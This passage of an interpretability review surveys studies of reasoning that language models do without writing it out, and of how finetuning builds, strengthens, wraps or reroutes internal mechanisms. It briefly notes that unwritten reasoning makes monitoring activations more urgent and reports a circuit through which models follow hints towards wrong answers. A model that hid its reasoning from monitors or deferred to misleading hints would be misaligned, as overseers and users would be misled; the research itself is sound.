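The learned directions also worked outside the problems used to find them. Directions learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 gave an IIA of 0.95 when tested with the range 2.51 to 5.51. Directions from the main experiment gave 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On 1,000 problems that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues think the model used the same mechanism on these problems and narrowly missed the right answer.

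They also ran the search on a LLaMA with random weights. IIA reached 69% at some positions, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%), and fell to zero on every transfer test. They could even find directions in this random network that shifted probability to the words "dog" and "give". A respectable IIA on the original problems is therefore not enough, and the transfer tests are essential.

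The study shows that a finetuned model can make a comparison internally and use the result without writing it down, although the algorithm is shallow. It doesn't show what finetuning contributed, because the baseline was a random network rather than the pretrained LLaMA. Swapping activations between the pretrained and finetuned versions would test this more directly.

### When a swap creates the mechanism

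An interchange can give the predicted answer by activating a pathway that the model normally never uses. Suppose the adding network has a third neuron, D, and outputs T + 2D, but D is zero on every real input. The network still ignores S, so it does not add in two steps.

With the same base and source as before, S is 5 in the base and 11 in the source, and D is 0 in both. Suppose we swap only the diagonal direction, along which S and D increase equally. The two states differ by 6 in S and 0 in D, so the part of the difference along the diagonal is 3 in each. After the swap, S is 8, D is 3 and the output is 9 + 2 × 3 = 15. The two-step algorithm predicts the same answer, and this agreement holds for every pair of problems. DAS could therefore find the diagonal and report an IIA of 100%, and testing transfer to new numbers would not reveal the mistake.

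Other checks would. If the experimenter swaps both S and D completely between the runs, the answer stays at 9, because D is zero in both. Swapping one direction therefore has an effect while swapping the whole plane that contains it has none, which is suspicious. The experimenter can also compare the altered state with the state on 6 + 5 + 4, a real problem with the values the swap was meant to create. On that problem S is 11, T is 15 and D is 0, which is nothing like the altered state.

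*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists such "interpretability illusions", a term from Makelov and colleagues, among the criticisms of causal abstraction. It also notes that other researchers have published counterarguments. Any swap takes the model somewhat outside its normal states, because it combines parts of two runs. The swapped-in values do occur on real inputs, though, whereas setting a component to zero may give it a value that doesn't. An unusual state alone doesn't invalidate a test, but it is a reason to check whether the effect travels through components that are active in normal runs.

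### Any algorithm, any network

The choice of translation between network and algorithm causes a deeper problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves that task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input. In addition, every answer must be reachable from some state of each layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

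A powerful enough translation can recover both inputs from the swapped activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and produce a state that makes the network output it. The translation then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only outputs the result.

The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks a name. Of the small Pythia language models tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Nonlinear translations still matched the algorithm to models of all sizes, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

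There are two partial defences. The first is a transfer test, since the nonlinear translations failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. The second is to use linear translations, which followed the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy much more closely as it learned. However, the researchers could not formally justify preferring linear translations, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They advise using linear translations if there is reason to believe the model stores the relevant values linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

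A comparison before and after finetuning therefore needs the same restrictions on the translation for both models. With no limit on complexity, the search could find a perfect match in both and hide a real change. Measuring how complex a translation each model needs is more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, simpler translations were enough later in training, and finetuning could have a similar effect.

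### Full accounts in late 2026

Whether such restrictions are reasonable depends on how models store information, and researchers disagreed about this in 2026. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that neurons themselves are understandable building blocks and that earlier evidence of arbitrary mixing had other causes. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. If this is right, researchers have less need for complicated translations. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay and its reception, calls it an important update but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what most neurons respond to also doesn't reveal how they work together on a particular problem.

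Researchers cannot yet fully explain even some tiny networks, at least by a strict standard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports on work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. One of the centre's main test tasks, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, resembles the list problem. The largest network that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It still does not fully understand one with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort. Hilton counts a network as understood if its accuracy can be derived from its structure, without estimating it from sample problems, and with as little as possible left unexplained. Brinkmann and colleagues' account of a network with 1.2 million parameters meets a looser standard. It identifies the main steps and shows that the model depends on several of them, which is closer to what a study of finetuning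 needs.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent.

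## Does the recovered structure hold when the problems change?

An intervention can show how a model solves the problems in the experiment. But a shortcut that works on those problems usually fails on some others of the same kind, where an algorithm would still work. Researchers therefore vary a task parameter, such as the number of steps, and compare the changes in accuracy and probe scores with those they would expect from an algorithm and from a shortcut.

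### What an algorithm and a shortcut predict

Suppose a model has to find c from these premises, without writing anything down first:

a = 9 + 4, b = a − 5, c = 3 + b

Solving step by step gives a = 13, b = 8 and c = 11. A shortcut is to ignore the variables and add the signed numbers: 9 + 4 − 5 + 3 = 11. This never produces the value of b.

Shuffling the premises to c = 3 + b, a = 9 + 4, b = a − 5 doesn't affect the shortcut, because the sum is the same in any order. It makes the step-by-step method harder, since the model can't compute c when it reads the first premise and must later find where each variable is defined.

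Replacing the second premise with b = 20 − a has the opposite effect. The correct values are now b = 7 and c = 10, and the number of steps is the same. But the minus sign is now in front of a variable, so the shortcut gives 9 + 4 + 20 + 3 = 36. The most informative changes, like this one, make the shortcut fail without adding steps to the algorithm.

| Change | If the model computes the steps | If the model uses a shortcut |
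|---|---|---|
| More steps | Accuracy stays high until the model runs out of layers. Probes find later values in later layers. | Accuracy depends on how often the shortcut happens to be right. Probes find intermediate values only as well as the inputs let them guess. |
| Longer input, same steps | Accuracy and probe scores change little, at least at familiar lengths. | Both drop if the shortcut relies on familiar positions or typical answers. |
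| Distractors, such as d = 7 + 2 | Accuracy holds, and probes still separate the needed premises from the others. | The sum includes the extra numbers and is wrong. Probes separate the premises poorly. |
| Different premise order | Accuracy may fall. Intermediate values appear at later positions or in later layers. | Adding up the numbers works as well as before. Probes find a running sum, not the variables' values. |
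| Different wording | Accuracy holds if the model understands the new wording, and a probe trained on the old one still works. | Both drop if the shortcut depends on particular words. |

These predictions are rough. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses a shortcut, and the results for GPT-2 on lists of 64 numbers fitted both explanations. Probe scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to the method, as they did for the finetuned LLaMA on ProofWriter problems with many distractors.

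Changing one parameter of a problem often changes others as well. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test that avoids much of this. Each problem is a series of assignments to variables, and the model must give their final values. The researchers generate a hard sequence and derive three easier versions with the same variables and assignment positions. They also present every problem in six formats. Small pretrained models were almost perfect on the easiest level in one format, but close to guessing when the same problems described changes to spreadsheet cells.

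### Arithmetic with ordered and shuffled premises

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, tested chains of additions and subtractions like the one above. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on problems with one to five steps. The model had to answer immediately. All arithmetic was modulo 23 (results wrap around to 0 after 22), so every number was a single token. They used 25,000 problem templates for training at each length from two to five steps. To prevent the model from recalling an intermediate result, they removed test problems that began with the same two or more steps as a training problem.

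When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% with seven, although it had never seen any that long.

Interventions suggested that this model worked step by step. Lin and colleagues first changed one number at the start of a problem and patched the resulting activations into the original run. The patches had the most effect at the end of each step, and in later layers for later steps. They then tested whether these activations held the intermediate results. In the problem a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, d is 15, and it stays 15 if the premises become a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10. Patching had little effect after a step whose result stayed the same in this way, but the effect continued when the result changed.

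They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes six tokens. With a six-token window, the model could no longer solve five-step problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the end of the previous step. The model apparently needed only the latest result and the current premise. But in these problems each variable always comes from the premise just before, so the model never had to read the variables' names. Lin and colleagues regard this fixed pattern as a kind of shortcut too.

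They then trained a model on the same problems with the premises shuffled. The table gives its percentage accuracy for three premise orders at test time. The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a model that only adds up signed numbers. After the first step, one in four steps subtracts a variable from a number. The sum is right if a problem has no such subtraction, and otherwise it is right by luck about once in 23 times. A problem with n steps has no such subtraction with probability (3/4)^(n − 1).

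| Steps | Forward | Reverse | Random | Adding signed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| 3 | 87 | 81 | 83 | 58 |
| 4 | 57 | 51 | 53 | 45 |
| 5 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 35 |
| 6 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 27 |

From about four steps on, the shortcut accounts for most of the steady decline, even though the decline looks like the result of the model having too few layers. With two or three steps, the model did clearly better than the shortcut would.

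On five-step problems in forward order, the model trained on randomly ordered premises had an accuracy of 92% with no subtracted variables, 20% with one and at most 5% with more. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered premises varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even with seven steps, so subtracting a variable isn't too hard for a network of this size. Performance collapsed when the training order was random, and the order at test time then made little difference. Pan and colleagues summarise the study as showing that performance collapses when the premise order is randomised, which doesn't distinguish training order from test order.

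Correct answers to the problems with subtracted variables would still not prove that a model computes the intermediate values. The example with b = 20 − a can also be solved as 3 + 20 − 9 − 4 = 10, by counting how many times each number is subtracted.

Finetuning pretrained models on shuffled premises gave better results. The next table shows their accuracy on five-step problems in random order, again in percentages.

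| Subtracted variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, finetuned | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, finetuned | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that these models still can't track variables. That seems too strong, because a model that only added up signed numbers would have failed on problems with even one subtracted variable. When they patched the finetuned GPT-2 Medium on three-step problems, the activations at a variable's token mattered only when the model had to subtract that variable. This suggests that the model added up the numbers where that worked and used the variable's value where it didn't.

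The researchers also gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) and told them to answer directly. All four did much worse as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% to about 30%, regardless of premise order. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. These results fit the shortcut, but 30% is well above guessing, and the researchers did not look inside these models.

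### Keeping track of rearranged objects

A model can also use a genuine algorithm other than the obvious one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave models sequences of permutations, which are instructions for rearranging three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each instruction. The researchers mainly finetuned Pythia-160M on 900,000 sequences of 100 permutations.

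The obvious method is to apply the permutations one after another, but a 12-layer model can't do 100 steps at a rate of one per layer. It can instead combine neighbouring permutations. The first layer combines pairs, the second combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. If h(t, l) is the result that layer l holds at position t, the rule is

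h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l − 1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where the dot means applying the left-hand permutation first. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. It doesn't produce the running order of the objects one instruction at a time, so a researcher looking for that sequence of steps could wrongly conclude that the model has no algorithm.

A variant, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes the parity of the whole sequence, which is whether its permutations amount to an even or an odd number of swaps. A model can compute this in a few layers, and it rules out half of the possible answers. For example, an even number of swaps can turn ABC only into ABC, BCA or CAB. The model then works out the rest by combining groups.

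Probes can distinguish the two algorithms. Under both, the number of positions where a probe correctly predicts the order of the objects should roughly double with each layer. Under the parity variant only, a linear probe should also recover the parity at every position in an early layer.

For the causal test, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position, in one layer at a time, to see whether the original answer came back. If the model uses the associative algorithm, the part they have to restore should get exponentially longer in later layers. If it uses the parity variant, the restoration should also work only partly over some range, because the parity is still wrong.

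The trained models fell into two groups that matched these patterns, and the probes and interventions always placed a given model in the same group. None appeared to apply the permutations one by one. Li and colleagues caution that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm.

Both groups of models were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, so using an algorithm did not guarantee success at every length. Models with the associative algorithm generally coped better with longer sequences. They began to get the parity and the exact order wrong at the same length, whereas the other models got the order wrong first and the parity wrong only at longer lengths. The type of mistake can therefore help distinguish the two groups even when overall accuracy does not.

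Finetuning on the same task could produce either algorithm. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm and untrained ones the parity variant, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed which algorithm a model learned. Li and colleagues could also get pretrained Pythia models to consistently learn the parity variant by first training them to predict parity.

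The 275-million-parameter transformers trained for *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* did less well. They were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, but at the hardest level, which includes swaps between variables, they didn't fully learn even sequences of those lengths. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues supplied the correct state after every permutation, while StateBench supplies only the final state.

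At the two easiest levels, where assignments only set variables to given values, the transformers learned the task well at the training lengths. Those with rotary position encodings, a common way to mark each token's position, also handled sequences about ten times longer, while those without position encodings failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Models built on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a stored state at each token, remained accurate up to 64,000 assignments at every level except the hardest.

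### Combining facts learned separately

In the arithmetic and permutation tasks, the prompt contains everything the model needs. When the model has to recall facts from its weights, how it learned them also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. Answering takes two lookups, or "hops", and Hay is the bridge entity that connects them.

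The facts covered 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 paraphrases. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could combine most of them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer the held-out questions without written steps, all four did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure this, the correct answers were also no more probable than answers to other questions.

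One possible explanation is that a model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so the bridge entity becomes available too late. Even then, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24. This did not help, and neither did an extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer.

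Llama did answer some of the questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when they were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. The same-document result is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning because, as the researchers note, the model may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing any steps. The training data never linked the fictional person to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined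 the two facts internally.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. They suggest that a bridge entity has two incompatible roles. Training on single facts teaches the model to represent Hay as an output, the next word to produce, but the second lookup needs Hay as an input.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for a similar mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact separately, but its two-hop training questions used only some of them. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of such questions in training, even when the first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the model always failed.

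In the failed cases, the lower layers still represented the bridge entity correctly, so a probe could find the right intermediate value even though the answer was wrong. For single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learned to use a bridge entity to look up the second fact. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal representations instead of words as inputs, substantially improved the results. So did a "looped" design, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers twice.

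This may also explain the results for Llama. The held-out invented facts had never been the second step of a longer question, whereas the real facts probably had, since pretraining text refers to well-known things in many indirect ways. It would also explain why moving the second facts to later layers did not help, since the model still learned them from words and not from internal representations. If so, a finetuned model's failure to combine new facts is weak evidence about whether it can combine facts from pretraining.

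### Logic learned on one dataset and tested on others

Researchers can also replace the whole dataset. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) finetuned copies of an older model, RoBERTa-large, on four sets of logic problems, froze each copy, and trained new probes on all four sets. A general ability to reason logically should have helped with the other datasets too.

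The recovered structure mostly did not hold when the problems changed. On RuleTaker, which asks whether a statement follows from facts and rules, a probe on the pretrained model had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The copy finetuned on RuleTaker reached 99% on that dataset but only 36% on LogicNLI, where guessing among the four possible answers gives 25%. The copy finetuned on LogicNLI reached 69% on RuleTaker, the largest gain on another dataset, while a copy finetuned on the simpler SimpleLogic problems stayed at 51%. In most copies, the probes improved on the pretrained model only in the last layers. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finetuning mostly taught the model statistical features of each dataset.

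The conclusion is plausible for a model of that period, but the probes could have missed useful steps because they read only a vector that finetuning had adapted to one dataset's labels. The first-token probes of Mosbach and colleagues had the same limitation. The gain from LogicNLI to RuleTaker also suggests that some of what the model learned was not specific to one dataset.

### How many steps current models can leave unwritten

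Newer models combine real facts much better than those Balesni and colleagues tested. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Models had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.

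Pretraining alone doesn't easily produce this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters after pretraining on a trillion tokens. The models had to follow a link from one person to another in the prompt and give the second person's birth year. Most scored close to the guessing rate of 33.3%, and changing the wording or the answer format made little difference.

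*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) counted hidden planning steps using graphs in which several branches of equal length start from one node. The model sees the connections in random order and must say which node next to the start leads to a given end point. The branches look alike, so the model has to trace a path through the graph. Each node on a branch after the starting node counts as one planning step.

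A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, and finetuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not finetune, managed seven with solved examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

The limit depends on training as well as on the network's depth. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length, with only the right answer as feedback. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter branches could handle up to eight. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work had trained small transformers to handle at least 15 steps by mixing easy and hard problems. When models wrote out the path, they learned to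 solve 20-step problems after 20 training updates.

The finetuned models' mistakes suggest an algorithm that stops too soon. On branches longer than those in training, the models often gave a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. This mistake made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model that traces the path backwards from the end point and runs out of steps would make it, but one that guesses among the first nodes would not.

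The strongest models of late 2026 may well exceed these figures, given the progress that Lindsey reports for Claude Mythos 5.2. Models still struggle with long sequences of updates. On StateBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well when each assignment set a variable to a given value. When assignments added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. StateBench was not designed to isolate steps that models do not write out, so its results are better evidence about the effect of length than about hidden reasoning.

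Reusing layers can raise the limit. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studied research models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. A model trained with a fixed number of loops solved chains of up to 15 hops at seven loops, and further loops did not help. When training varied the number of loops, the longest chain a model could solve grew with every loop, reaching 25 hops at ten loops.

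## Does finetuning on a task build new mechanisms or reuse old ones?

Researchers have found evidence that finetuning can add new steps to a model's computation, strengthen existing ones, and connect existing ones to the output. Their results differ partly because they study different tasks and partly because they disagree about what counts as the same mechanism.

### Four accounts of an improvement

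Existing steps can become connected to the output in two ways, so there are four accounts to compare. The list problem can illustrate each of them:

- **New mechanism:** The pretrained model can't rank numbers, and finetuning builds the steps for doing so.
- **Strengthened mechanism:** The pretrained model ranks numbers unreliably, and after finetuning the same components do it better.
- **Thin addition:** The pretrained model already finds the third smallest number, and the new task is to return that number plus one. Finetuning leaves the ranking alone and adds a last step.
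- **Rerouting:** The pretrained model ranks numbers only when a sentence asks it to. After finetuning, a bare list triggers the same steps.

These accounts make different predictions for probes and for circuits, the subsets of components that reproduce a model's behaviour when the rest is disabled.

| Account | Probes | Circuits and interventions |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | Intermediate values become readable only after finetuning. | The old circuit does poorly by itself in the finetuned model, which needs other components or connections. |
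| Strengthened mechanism | The values are readable before finetuning and clearer afterwards. | The same components do the same jobs and account for most of the improvement. |
| Thin addition | The old values stay as readable as before. | Deleting a small, late part of the model brings the old behaviour back. |
| Rerouting | The values are readable in the base model on prompts that trigger the mechanism. | The components themselves hardly change, but different inputs activate them. |

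A single model can fit several accounts, for example if finetuning strengthens one step and builds the next.

### A wrapper around a letter counter

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, found evidence for thin additions, which they call "wrappers". They divide each input x into a part that identifies the task and a part x_d that holds the data. A capability C is a function f_C of the data. A model M has this capability if, for every input that calls for the task, a linear readout of some layer l gives the correct result:

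Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

By this definition, a model can have a capability without outputting the result. For example, a model that has stopped answering with the number of a's in a string still has the capability if a linear readout can recover that number from one of its layers. This definition is generous because it includes values that no later step uses. The researchers present it as an idealisation.

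They also call an old capability strongly relevant to a new task if some transformation of its result solves the new task in general, and weakly relevant if the transformation works only on the finetuning data.

The experiments used two kinds of small transformer. For one kind, the researchers wrote a counting program and compiled it into transformer weights with the Tracr library, so they knew exactly how the model counted. They trained the other kind on strings from a formal grammar, with special tokens for the task and the letter to count. In pretraining, that letter was usually "a", but it was "b" in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of cases, depending on the model.

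The researchers then finetuned the models to count b. They planted a spurious cue in some or all of the finetuning strings by including exactly one more b than a. A model can get the right answer on these strings by counting the a's and adding one, but this rule fails on strings without the cue.

Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining did well after finetuning only when the test strings also had the cue. Models that had counted b more often in pretraining learned to count it in any string if some of the finetuning strings lacked the cue.

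To test whether the first group had put a wrapper around the old skill, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a. After finetuning with a small learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this skill, and accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. Although the researchers selected the neurons for this effect, deleting so few could hardly have supplied a procedure for counting, so most of that procedure must have survived finetuning.

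Probe results supported this conclusion. The researchers tested the probes on strings without the cue, because on strings with it a probe could have obtained the number of a's by subtracting one from the new answer. In most conditions, a linear probe could still decode the old count, with about the same pattern across layers as before finetuning.

The researchers also tested reverse finetuning, in which they trained the finetuned models on the old task again and measured how quickly they recovered. When pretraining had often involved counting b, which the researchers treat as strong relevance, accuracy on counting a returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When pretraining had rarely involved counting b, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count b but not a in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and the larger learning rate to learn to count a. With weak relevance,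 then, the finetuned models recovered the skill only moderately faster than the comparison model learned it.

Finetuning damaged the old skill most when the skill was only weakly relevant to the new task and the learning rate was the larger of the two, a tenth of the average pretraining rate instead of a hundredth. The probes' accuracy dropped only under those conditions. In the compiled models, attention stayed on the letter a at the smaller rate, even though the task was now to count b. It changed only with the larger rate and finetuning data that had no cue.

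The spurious cue lets the model get the right answer by adding one to a result it already computes, which makes finetuning unusually likely to add only a thin wrapper. Few realistic tasks are so simply related to something the model already computes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that old skills survive finetuning than that new skills are usually wrappers.

The researchers tested whether pretrained capabilities survive finetuning in more realistic models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They pretrained models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then finetuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. At the lower learning rate, none of the three removed a meaningful amount of the information that probes used to detect a twist. The result was similar but weaker at the higher rate.

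Reverse finetuning also brought the twists back quickly. With one method at the higher learning rate, 12% of stories had a twist after finetuning, the same share as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the finetuned model and 31% for the other model. After 3,000 steps the difference had nearly gone, at 75% and 81%. Another method had left twists in 44% of stories, so there was less to recover.

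### How long an unused skill survives

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why the learning rate matters. The researchers pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, then finetuned them on text that used only some of these expansions (three of six for every symbol in the main experiment).

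The finetuned models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from about half to nearly zero. But the models could still interpret them. Replacing a permitted expansion in the context with a deleted one of the same meaning hardly changed the model's internal state. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the early change to a consistent push from the training data and the late one to accumulated noise. The optimiser they used, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the changes all go in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they go randomly up and down, it moves only about η√t. To move a weight by a distance d therefore takes about

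d/η steps with a consistent push, and (d/η)² steps with noise.

A learning rate ten times higher should therefore suppress a behaviour ten times faster but destroy the representation behind it a hundred times faster. Measurements at three learning rates fitted both rules. Jain and colleagues also used two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten. If the same rules applied to their models, 10,000 steps at the higher rate would have done as much random damage as a million steps at the lower one.

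The pattern also appeared in a transformer pretrained on English and French and then finetuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its representation of French sentences deteriorated only after the hundredth. Until then it could relearn French immediately, but afterwards relearning was much harder. Whether researchers find an old skill intact therefore depends partly on when they test for it. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the deterioration, while weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, could make it happen sooner.

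### Tracking the contents of boxes

In these experiments, finetuning suppressed a skill or replaced it with another. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a skill that improved. Their prompts state which object is in each of seven boxes and end with an unfinished sentence about one of them, as in "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the". They compared LLaMA 7B with three finetuned versions. Vicuna was finetuned on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with low-rank adaptation and FLoat with full finetuning. None of the data was designed to teach the box task.

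The researchers first looked for the circuit in the original LLaMA. They replaced the signals between pairs of attention heads with signals from unrelated prompts, kept the heads where this did the most harm, and removed those that contributed little. This left 72 heads in four groups:

- Structure Readers, which gather information about a box from the text around its label
- Position Detectors, which work out where in the list of boxes the right object is
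- Position Transmitters, which pass this position to the last token
- Value Fetchers, which attend to the object at that position and copy it into the answer

The researchers checked these roles by swapping activations between prompts. If the source prompt asks about the third box and the base prompt about the first, swapping in the source's position signal should make the model name the third object in the base prompt. The Position Detectors and Position Transmitters behaved this way. The researchers could not establish the Structure Readers' role by swapping, and named them after their attention pattern.

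They then kept the same 72 heads in each finetuned model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Guessing among the seven boxes would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| Model | Whole model | LLaMA's 72-head circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

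Random sets of the same number of heads had almost zero accuracy. The old circuit therefore still works in the finetuned models, and in the two arithmetic models it works better than in LLaMA. However, 0.73 is less than halfway from 0.66 to 0.82, so most of the improvement depends on other heads. The same search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. The extra heads had the same four roles.

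To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave LLaMA and a finetuned model the same prompt, then replaced the output of one group of heads in LLaMA with the corresponding output from the finetuned model. Replacing the Value Fetchers' output raised LLaMA to the finetuned model's accuracy, and replacing the Position Transmitters' output also helped considerably. LLaMA's later layers could use signals from the finetuned models, which shows that the models still encode the information in compatible ways.

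This result does not show that the Value Fetchers themselves improved, because their output contains the chosen object and so depends on every earlier step. If finetuning had improved only the position signal, the finetuned model's Value Fetchers would still pick the right object more often, and copying their output into LLaMA would still repair its answers. The gain from the Position Transmitters suggests that part of the improvement arose earlier. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws this distinction, and treats swapping activations between models as a way to see where a signal flows once the model has written it. Finding the signal's source requires moving weights from one model to the other.

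Mixing two models can also have effects that neither has by itself. In one pair, Laubrock found that inserting the finetuned model's later states into the base model moved the base model's judgments by more than the full difference between the two models. A swap that reaches the finetuned model's level without exceeding it, as the Value Fetcher swap did, is easier to interpret.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that finetuning enhances an existing mechanism, and note that they studied one task in three finetuned models. The roles of the attention heads support this conclusion, but the researchers treated all the feedforward parts as belonging to the circuit, so they would have missed any new mechanism that finetuning built there.

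### An old mechanism with a new trigger

The clearest example of rerouting involves a bias towards answers hinted at in the prompt. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Most base models follow these hints in plain text but seldom do in chat format.

Finetuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model finetuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads to their state without the hint undid 54% to 73% of the wrong answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

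Finetuning did not need to change these heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a finetuned model, it still followed hints about as often. The base model also became more susceptible to hints without any training when they placed eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question, which raised the share of wrong answers in line with the hint from 22% to 69%.

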